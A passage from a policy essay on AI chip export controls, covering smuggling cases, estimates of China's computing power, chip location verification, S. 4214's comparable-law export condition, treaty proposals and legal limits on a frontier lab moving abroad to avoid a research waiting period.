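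Very little of this traffic appears in public records that identify the chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS says this is almost certainly an undercount, so judging the controls only by documented shipments would make them look more effective than they are.

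### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes from one prosecution. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* recounts that on 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two colleagues. Prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary company, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. The defendants allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment explicitly places a smaller amount, $510 million worth of servers, in China after shipments in April and May 2025.

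Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, is a less clear case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia inspected the company's sites, it found servers and racks with room for about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had checked other warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia also told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

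The US government has moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and in June 2025 federal agents inspected Megaspeed's premises and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation. The two departments did not publicly confirm the investigation until 16 November 2026, in a statement that referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred" (The Express Tribune, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, 2026). According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported another 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. Those chips were worth about $787 million and amount to roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents.

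A two-year investigation can still deter a company that expects to be in business afterwards. It does little to deter someone avoiding a 60-day waiting period, who will have finished the work before inspectors arrive.

### Renting, licences and domestic chips

Chinese developers got round the controls mainly by means other than smuggling, such as using chips in data centres abroad. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home while the chips stayed in Malaysia (Fortune 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal).

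ChinaTalk tried to add up every source of Chinese computing power. Its figures cover the period before the November 2026 rule on rentals.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
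| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| All sources | about 2,800,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

Rented and smuggled chips together make up about half the total. ChinaTalk calls the rental figure the most uncertain. It is based on known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and scaled up to account for undiscovered ones. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power China's models would need, also came to about 2.8 million.

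ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a distance. This seems wrong if the chips are all in one place. During training the chips mostly exchange data with one another, so it hardly matters whether the engineer who started the job is in Johor or Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

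Some chips reached Chinese companies because the rules, or the officials applying them, allowed it. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips before the US government began requiring a licence in April 2025. FDD, a think tank that favours strict controls, argues in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms may also have sold an unknown number of high-end chips to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies for more than a year, while the Commerce Department left its licence requirement unclear.

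The largest change in policy came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip the US government had ever approved for sale there, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. On the same day, federal prosecutors announced a smuggling case in which they argued that Chinese access to such chips would undermine American national security, CyberScoop reported.

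An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so licensed exports of 660,000 H200s would supply as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. Deliveries were slow to begin. Nvidia was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers in March 2026, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), but ChinaTalk still described the orders as being in regulatory limbo that spring and left them out of its total. Deliveries are uncertain partly because Beijing also limits chip imports.

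China's domestic AI chips are improving, but they are slower than Nvidia's and far fewer are made. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese producer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Huawei's best chip this year does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

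Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in most leading AI chips. Part of its output so far has depended on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and on processor silicon from TSMC, so some chips the table counts as Chinese contain foreign parts. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

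How well these chips train frontier models is less clear. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. But the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the plausibility of that claim as worth investigating. If the claim is true, Chinese chips are adequate for a serious developer that can get enough of them.

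### Batches of thousands

The 660,000 H100-equivalents are spread across different sites rather than gathered in one very large cluster. Epoch AI assumes in its model that between 20 and 200 dealers were selling chips in 2025. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company. That order was large enough that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation.

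xAI's Colossus started with 100,000 H100s. A developer buying 300 chips at a time would need more than 330 orders to match that, and even at William's scale it would need 42. The chips would be different models from different sellers, and Nvidia wouldn't provide support when something failed.

Frontier clusters have also grown. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China over two years is a little over half of Colossus 2's capacity.

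The grey market therefore suits a university, or a company that wants to run a finished model, much better than a frontier lab. The alleged Supermicro scheme is the exception, since its 141,000 H100-equivalents are more than Colossus had when it opened. A scheme that large needed insiders at a major server maker, and it still ended in arrests. A lab that had moved abroad and lost its legal supply would find it easier to rent computing power, as Chinese companies did, than to buy chips on the grey market, because the operator delivers a working cluster and repairs it.

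A waiting period is a harder case because a few thousand smuggled chips could be quite useful for the small experiments used to develop a model's successor.

### What a three-month gap shows

Despite these shortages, China's best models are close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The gap depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

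Four years of controls should be judged against what would have happened without them. With unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers might by now be level with American developers or ahead of them. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations in January 2026.

Following other developers also takes fewer resources than leading them. The first developer to reach a given level has to run all the experiments that fail, while those behind it know that the goal is reachable and often roughly how to reach it. Better algorithms then reduce the computing power needed to get there. A follower with far fewer chips can stay a few months behind for a long time, and the size of the gap is weak evidence of how well it would do if it had to lead.

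Benchmark scores also don't measure how much a country can do with a model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that this parity would not reflect the larger American advantage in total computing power. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Two countries with equally good models could therefore run very different numbers of copies, which matters a great deal once the copies are doing AI research.

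If a country with roughly a seventh of the world's computing power can stay within three to seven months of the frontier, denying it chips delays a dangerous capability and reduces the scale at which the country can use its models, but doesn't keep the capability out of its hands, as is sometimes claimed for the controls.

Some of the closeness between Chinese and American models may come from distillation. Chip controls don't affect it, because a developer needs only an account with an American model to collect its answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Kimi's developer Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing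 gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of these people is neutral, and no public measurement settles how much distillation contributed.

The case for a waiting period depends on how Chinese developers stay close to American ones. If they mainly copy American models, slowing those models would slow them too, and they would struggle to overtake. If they rely on their own research, they would continue at full speed during the wait, and Lifland's median delay of about two months would use up most of a three-month lead. Unreleased models may make the American lead larger than the public comparison suggests, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

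### Checking where a chip is

The main problem in both the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases was that the US government could not determine where the chips were. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would enable exporters to do so. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The bill's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

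The mechanism does not have to be electronic. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certification by an American company that still controls the chips, and location checks by "ping", and leaves room for other methods. Any one of these could be enough. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that periodic audits give a smuggler time to move things around and that inspections should be unannounced. The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest the objection is sound.

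A ping check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted landmark server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Johor gets the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device near the server.

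The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. It already offers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

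The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A July article reproduced on the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) page reported that senators would add it to their version. In mid-November it was still one of three chip-security bills being considered for inclusion, with the final text due in December 2026.

Location checks would have been very useful in both big cases. Dummy servers can't sign a reply, and a check on Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would have shown within hours how many were responding from Malaysia. A disconnected chip can't be located, but inspectors would at least know from its failure to respond where to go first. The requirement would apply only to new exports, so it would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved.

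The location checks would not show who is renting a chip or what it is computing. The engineers with the hard drives used chips that were at their declared locations. If a San Francisco lab sent its successor research to Malaysia on the third day of a waiting period, the chips there would also be at their declared location, and every chip in the cluster would pass.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would give the government some control over chips already exported, whereas now it can mostly only threaten to withhold the next shipment. It could refuse to renew the licence of a data centre that served a lab breaking the waiting period, if it had some other way to learn of the violation.

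## Making chip exports depend on comparable rules abroad

The methods described so far all require the United States to find out what a foreign data centre is doing. It could instead leave that job to the foreign government by imposing a comparable-law condition, which bans exports to any country that lacks rules similar to the exporter's own. If the United States adopted a waiting period, Canada could keep buying Nvidia's chips only if it adopted one too. A lab that moved to Toronto to escape the delay would then face it there, and so would researchers who resigned to found a company in Vancouver. A San Francisco lab that ran its successor research on chips in Quebec would also face the delay if the Canadian law covered all work done on chips in Canada.

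Canada could also refuse to adopt comparable rules. But a lab that moved there would then struggle to get new chips, and without them a frontier developer would gain little from looser regulation.

### The export ban in S. 4214

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), a U.S. Senate bill, would make chip exports depend on comparable rules abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It has not become law.

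Most of the bill concerns data centres in the United States. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day of enactment until Congress had passed laws that met the requirements in section 3(b)(1) and had expressly ended the moratorium. On its own, this would give developers a strong reason to build in Canada or the Gulf. Section 4 therefore requires the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of AI hardware to any country without "statutes or regulations that are comparable" to those laws.

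*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race to build dangerous AI. The bill's findings cite Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to slow down or pause if other countries did the same. The ban looks like an attempt to meet that condition.

The ban covers semiconductors, integrated circuits and any product that contains them, including computers, networking equipment and storage. It has no performance threshold, so it can cover a hard drive as well as an H100. It applies only if the hardware is for an AI data centre, or otherwise for training or deploying AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. Section 3 defines an AI data centre broadly enough to include some scientific supercomputers that never run AI. That definition applies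 only to section 3, so the term has no stated meaning in the export ban, though a court would probably borrow the section 3 definition.

The ban's wording could have odd results because it doesn't require the data centre to be in the country that receives the hardware. Read literally, it would stop a company from sending chips to Mexico for assembly into servers bound for Texas.

The ban would also leave out much that affects whether AI development moves abroad to escape regulation. It would not cover lithography machines, which go to chip factories rather than data centres, so a country that failed the test could still buy the equipment to make its own chips unless other controls prevented it. Data centres already running AI abroad could keep operating, because continuing to use a chip is neither an export nor a transfer, and the ban would not stop an American lab from renting them.

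### Which country would qualify

Section 3(b)(1) describes laws that Congress has yet to write. They must ensure that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, and that workers share in the gains from AI, including through policies to prevent job displacement. Data centres built after the moratorium must not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies. They must create union jobs with prevailing wages, and affected communities must have the power to reject them.

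No country appears to have all of this, and the United States certainly doesn't. China may come closest on approval, since it requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, but its local governments subsidise data centres. Denmark has strong unions but, like the rest of the EU, doesn't require government approval before a general-purpose AI model goes on sale. The United Arab Emirates, an obvious destination for a developer leaving America, doesn't allow trade unions.

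"Comparable" need not mean identical, and the bill provides no criteria, deadline or appeal, so a lot would depend on who decides, presumably the Secretary of Commerce. One Secretary might accept the EU's AI Act as close enough, while another might go through the list item by item and have to decide whether Denmark, for example, has an equivalent of a law sharing AI wealth "with the people of the United States."

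S. 4214 would therefore work as a nearly general ban on the day of enactment. It has no grace period, and legislation takes time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, for example, and the act entered into force in August 2024. A foreign government that wanted to comply quickly would have to copy American laws that did not yet exist. Passing the test would also exempt a country only from this ban, so China would still face all the other controls on chips even if it passed.

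The sponsors may not mind this. If nobody can build data centres in the United States and hardly anyone can import the hardware to build them elsewhere, the growth of AI computing slows almost everywhere, which is what they want. The ban could therefore slow construction even if no other country changed its laws. It would do much less to slow research. The approval requirement applies to products before their release, so a country could satisfy it while letting a lab immediately use a new model to develop its successor. To support a waiting period before such use, the export condition would have to require other countries to impose one.

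The main objections to an export ban this wide predate the bill. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) predicts that if the United States restricted chips to every other country, including allies, American cloud companies would lose foreign markets and allies would retaliate. Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls over chipmaking equipment, and in the worst case drop the ones they have. Allies might resent S. 4214 less, because Americans would have accepted a limit on construction too. But neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands would clearly pass the test, so the United States would be denying AI hardware to countries whose help it needs to make the ban work.

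### Two attempts at worldwide licensing

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far more detailed about which countries could have chips, but its limits did not depend on those countries' AI laws. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it divided the world into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off. Every other country could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Even the higher limit is only as many H100s as xAI's Colossus had when it opened.

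Cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed the national caps, placing up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country of the middle group and up to 25% in the group as a whole. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. These limits were directly relevant to companies moving AI development abroad, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed avoiding the offshoring of AI among the rule's aims. But the rule would not have stopped a lab from leaving for an allied country such as Canada or Britain, whatever it planned to do there.

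The rule gave governments little reason to change their laws because it did not mention any way to join the favoured group, which excluded Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The Carnegie Endowment recommended telling governments that they could be promoted, but not exactly which reforms this would require, to preserve bargaining power. That approach might suit a negotiation over trade or investment, but it would suit a comparable-law condition badly because a legislature needs to know what to enact.

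The rule's quick abandonment would also discourage any government thinking of legislating to win better access. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, after four months, that it was giving the rule up. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that this announcement was not a final action, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until the chip rule of November 2026 removed most of it. A parliament that had started work on a law in January 2025 to earn more chips would have lost its reward before it could pass the law. A condition in an act of Congress would be harder to drop than one in a department's rule.

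In March 2026 the Trump administration considered its own worldwide scheme for chip exports. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (Alper and Nellis, Reuters, 2026) describes a draft under which a country wanting large numbers of chips might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. It would be exempt only if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that prevented linking them into a cluster. A foreign company wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government.

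Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a draft export rule whose top tier covers projects of more than 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, roughly equivalent to 500,000 H100s. For these projects, the host government would have to give security assurances and the recipient would have to make a "matching investment" in American AI. Saif Khan, a former security official in the Biden administration, thought the draft could help stop chips spreading but objected to applying it everywhere. He said its breadth suggested that the Trump administration wanted leverage in negotiations with allies more than it wanted security.

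Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that a government website listed the draft as withdrawn on 13 March, about a week after the first reports. Three days later the Commerce Department opened a new phase of a programme to promote exports of American AI systems. The government assurances in the draft could have included a promise to enforce a waiting period, but no published account suggests that anyone proposed this.

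### Chips as part of an agreement

A treaty would avoid the awkwardness of one country judging another's laws. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Members would also restrict research on better algorithms and have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site open to inspection.

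Treaty members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to non-members would carry a presumption of denial. Each sale of chipmaking equipment, even to a member, would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council. The rules for equipment would be stricter because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave with its factories intact. Countries outside the treaty could still rent chips inside it, under the same monitoring as everyone else.

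The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would settle most of what S. 4214 leaves open. A country would qualify for chip exports by joining, a technical body would set the standards, and inspectors would check whether members keep to them. But the agreement can't start until the United States and China accept it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

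They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, among others, but acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it and that North Korea did so after leaving. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is more encouraging. It restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members but exempts any that the parties find to be complying anyway, which is very nearly the same as requiring comparable laws. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. However, substitutes for the chemicals arrived fairly quickly, so countries could join without giving up refrigeration.

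LawAI proposes using chips to win over China in particular. Amodei's September essay recommends both restricting China's supply of chips and making a deal with China on the pace of AI. LawAI argues that these two policies conflict, because if both countries stopped using AI to speed up AI research, the one with more chips would pull ahead. That would be the United States for as long as export controls lasted. China would be giving up its best chance of catching up, which is to find better algorithms, and getting nothing in return. LawAI concludes that China would do better to refuse the deal and put all its resources into algorithms.

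LawAI proposes an exchange in which China would agree to ban recursive self-improvement and the United States would give it access to the world's chips on equal terms. The export controls would stay until China agreed, because lifting them is what the United States has to offer. LawAI accepts that Chinese developers might catch up or take the lead after such a deal. It compares the result to the American and Soviet arms treaties, which left the two sides with roughly equal numbers of warheads.

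This reasoning is persuasive for a lasting ban but somewhat less so for a 60-day waiting period, which slows research on algorithms without ending it. China would keep most of its chance of catching up and might accept less than equal access. The exchange would also be hard to reverse, because a government could abandon its research rule in a day and keep using the delivered chips for years. Shipping the chips in instalments, each after a satisfactory inspection, would reduce this risk.

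The United States has already given away some of the chip access it could have traded for comparable rules. When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its licensing policy for chip exports to China in January 2026, the conditions included third-party testing, a cap on sales and limits on military use. None of the conditions that Fudan University lists concerned the pace of AI research.

### Whether the argument holds

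Applied to the waiting period, the case for a comparable-law condition runs as follows.

1. The United States and its allies control the supply of chips that frontier research needs.
2. Nobody else would supply the destination.
3. The destination's government would rather have the chips than a more lenient rule.
4. Someone can judge whether the destination's rule is comparable, and check that the destination enforces it.
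5. So a developer gains nothing by moving there.

The United States has strong control over future chip deliveries, because its foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips made abroad, but much weaker control over chips already installed. By Epoch AI's figures, somewhat less than a fifth of the AI computing power added since 2022 is outside both the United States and China, and a lab could use some of it immediately. Scher and colleagues want governments to track down existing chips for this reason. They argue that even if those chips were a small share of the total, there would be enough to train a dangerous system.

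The threat to withhold new chips does little to deter a lab from skipping a 60-day wait, but it has more influence on governments. A government that hopes to host an AI industry has to plan for the next ten years, and without new chips that industry would be obsolete in about three years.

The more countries the condition shuts out, the better the prospects for another supplier. Huawei's expected output this year is about 4% of Nvidia's, and Chinese developers want all of it, so a country cut off tomorrow could not simply switch to Huawei, though it might over a longer period. The Carnegie Endowment warns that countries would have a strong incentive to support Chinese chipmaking if it became their only way to get a reliable supply. Few countries would be in that position if nearly all met the condition, but hardly any would meet the one in S. 4214, which would create a world market for whatever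 Huawei could make.

Whether a government prefers chips to lenient rules depends on what it would lose under stricter rules. Most countries have no frontier developer, so today they would lose only the chance to attract a lab seeking to avoid a waiting period, and that lab would not come without chips. The United Arab Emirates has already made concessions for chips that seem much larger than accepting a 60-day rule. According to Fudan University, it removed Huawei equipment, accepted American security conditions and committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

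But the Emirates gave money and equipment, and governments may be more protective of their laws and sovereignty. The Fudan analysis objects that the licensing draft would have turned data centres in Europe and South-East Asia into something like American enclaves, with US officials checking servers and reading logs. Some governments would refuse on principle to let another country dictate their laws. China is a harder case still, because it has its own chips and sees AI as a matter of national power. As LawAI argues, a condition that offered China nothing beyond the present controls would probably change nothing there.

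The list also depends on the United States carrying out the threat, and recent events give foreign governments reason to doubt that it would. The Diffusion Rule never came into use, and the administration dropped the licensing draft after chipmakers' shares fell and a White House official disowned it. Refusing chips to Canada would cost Nvidia sales and annoy an ally, over research that might never cause visible harm. If Canadian ministers expected Washington to give way, they could leave their rules unchanged and wait.

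Judging whether two laws are comparable is difficult, but the United States has done it before. Since 1989 American law has banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that endanger sea turtles, with an exemption for countries whose protection is comparable to the American programme. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the test unfairly by insisting on essentially the same programme as its own. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that required only comparable effectiveness. A waiting period is easier to compare than most regulation because it consists largely of a number of days, a definition of a new model and a list of forbidden uses. Publishing a template law that most governments could copy would also ease the Carnegie Endowment's concern that Washington lacks the staff for dozens of separate negotiations.

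S. 4214 requires only that a country have comparable laws "in effect", so a government could pass a waiting period, assign nobody to enforce it and still receive chips. A test of effectiveness, like the one for shrimp, would need evidence of what happens inside laboratories. Inspectors can recognise a large training run by the number of chips involved and the traffic between them. But a waiting period also restricts what a finished model does, and Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to verify that an existing AI isn't doing dangerous research than to detect the training of a new one. Canadian inspectors would have no better way to verify this than American ones, but they would have the legal right to enter a building in Toronto.

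## Stopping an AI company from leaving

If no foreign government will copy a state's rule, the state can still try to keep its developers at home with exit controls, which stop a firm from taking its chips, money, model weights or know-how out of the country. No frontier lab has yet tried to leave the United States, so nobody knows for certain how well American exit controls would work on one. China went further in 2026 and forced the reversal of a startup's sale after the startup had moved abroad.

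### The argument that American labs can't leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop a lab from leaving without any new law. According to the essay, a lab would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property to escape the US government's reach completely. A company that reincorporated in Toronto but still rented servers from Amazon would remain within that reach.

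The president could block most of that. Taking chips out of the country is an export even if the company doesn't sell them, so the Export Administration Regulations apply. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most American sanctions, lets the president, after declaring an emergency, freeze assets and prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president can use either power without a vote in Congress, and people who defy the orders can go to prison.

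Redwood Research also thinks a lab could not leave in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would know, and the lab would have to ship millions of chips, while smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. Founders who abandoned everything and started again abroad would lose their competitive position, unless they were already far ahead. The government would also want to stop a lab from leaving. Redwood Research compares the shock to Lockheed Martin, the American arms maker, announcing a move to Canada. It concludes that labs can't bargain by threatening to relocate.

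This argument is strong for a company that wants to escape the US government entirely, but weaker for a lab that only wants to avoid a waiting period. Such a lab can run the restricted work abroad and leave the rest of its business in San Francisco.

### Chips and money

Many exports are legal, including shipments of H100s to Britain or Canada, so the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to impose a new requirement to stop them. It can do this quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for a particular export. But the letter must be based on a danger that the regulations recognise, and exports to Canada pose little such danger.

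Labs also rent much of their computing power. Amazon and Google supply a lot of Anthropic's, and Microsoft and Oracle supply a lot of OpenAI's. This partly supports Redwood Research's case, since a lab can't ship chips that belong to Amazon. But a lab can also rent computing power abroad without exporting any chips.

It is uncertain how much computing power the lab could rent abroad. Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each company's chips are, so it relied on the fact that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. American cloud companies also own some of the computing power in other countries, and they would have to cut the lab off there too if ordered to. The remaining computing power is probably too little to keep a lab at the frontier for years, but it may be enough for a few months of research on a successor.

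Redwood Research's least convincing claim is that gradual moves would provoke a similar backlash. A lab could open a research office in London one year and rent a data centre in Norway the next, and officials would have little reason to object to either. In 2025 OpenAI joined a plan for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with the Trump administration's support. If the government intervenes early, it has to block foreign expansion that it generally wants, but if it waits, much of the lab's work may already be abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how far such a move could go, but the government never enforced it.

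IEEPA could stop the final steps of even a gradual move. The statute requires a foreign interest, which is easy to show because a lab's new Canadian parent company would be foreign. It also requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, but here the threat would start with an American company's decision to leave. The government would answer that the danger lies in frontier AI coming under foreign control. Redwood Research expects that answer to succeed, and it probably would, because courts very rarely question a president's declaration of an emergency.

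The Supreme Court limited IEEPA in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research argues in a footnote that the ruling does not extend to an order against leaving, because tariffs are taxes and such an order would be an outright restriction. The text of IEEPA supports this argument, because it expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exports and never mentions taxes. However, three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim powers of vast economic importance, and a lab ordered to stay would cite their reasoning.

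An ally that wanted the lab could make all this harder. Redwood Research suggests that the government could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and denying it particular American services. The best precedent for this approach is from 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. Large European companies pulled out of Iran, although their own governments wanted them to stay, because they depended on American banks and customers. A London bank would face the same choice about whether to handle payroll for a lab that had moved to Britain. But Britain would want to keep a frontier lab far more than Europe wanted trade with Iran, and might lend the lab money itself.

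### Weights and know-how

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent abroad over a 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. Redwood Research argues that the theft or removal of weights would be discovered because a highly capable model would appear abroad without a long training run behind it. That would catch a lab that put the model on sale, but probably not one that used it only for research, and in both cases the copy would already have left the country.

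Redwood Research also assumes that moving the intellectual property would be illegal, which is doubtful for weights under the present rules. The AI Diffusion Rule put weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, under entry 4E091, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times what DeepSeek used for V3. The government never enforced the entry, and according to Morrison Foerster the chip rule of November 2026 formally removed it. A lab can now probably send its weights to most countries without a licence, unless the bureau has told it that it needs one.

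IEEPA may not fill the gap, because Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials" in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked orders against TikTok, whose users share videos and other information. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. A lab would argue that they are information, and the government would reply that numbers only a computer can use are more like a machine than a book. The exemption leaves out some material already under export control, so putting weights back on the control list could also strengthen the government's case under IEEPA. If the lab won, the government could still freeze the bank accounts it uses to pay for chips and engineers.

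Know-how is even harder to control. Export law tries to control it when one person reveals it to another. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American engineer who explains a controlled technique to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco has therefore exported it to Canada. Sharing it with American citizens or permanent residents is not an export, because they are not foreign persons. The rule currently does little to keep AI research in the United States, because no entry on the control list specifically covers methods of training language models.

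Redwood Research thinks that what people remember is probably not enough to compete with labs that kept their weights. Anthropic's history is some evidence against this. Its founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 without OpenAI's weights, and the company now has some of the world's strongest models. But this took several years, money from American investors, and chips from Amazon and Google. Mistral, which former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded in Paris in 2023, had less money and computing power and has not led the field. Experienced people can apparently rebuild a frontier lab if they have enough money and computing power, so controls on chips and money also limit what they can do with their know-how, even though no law can stop them from taking it abroad.

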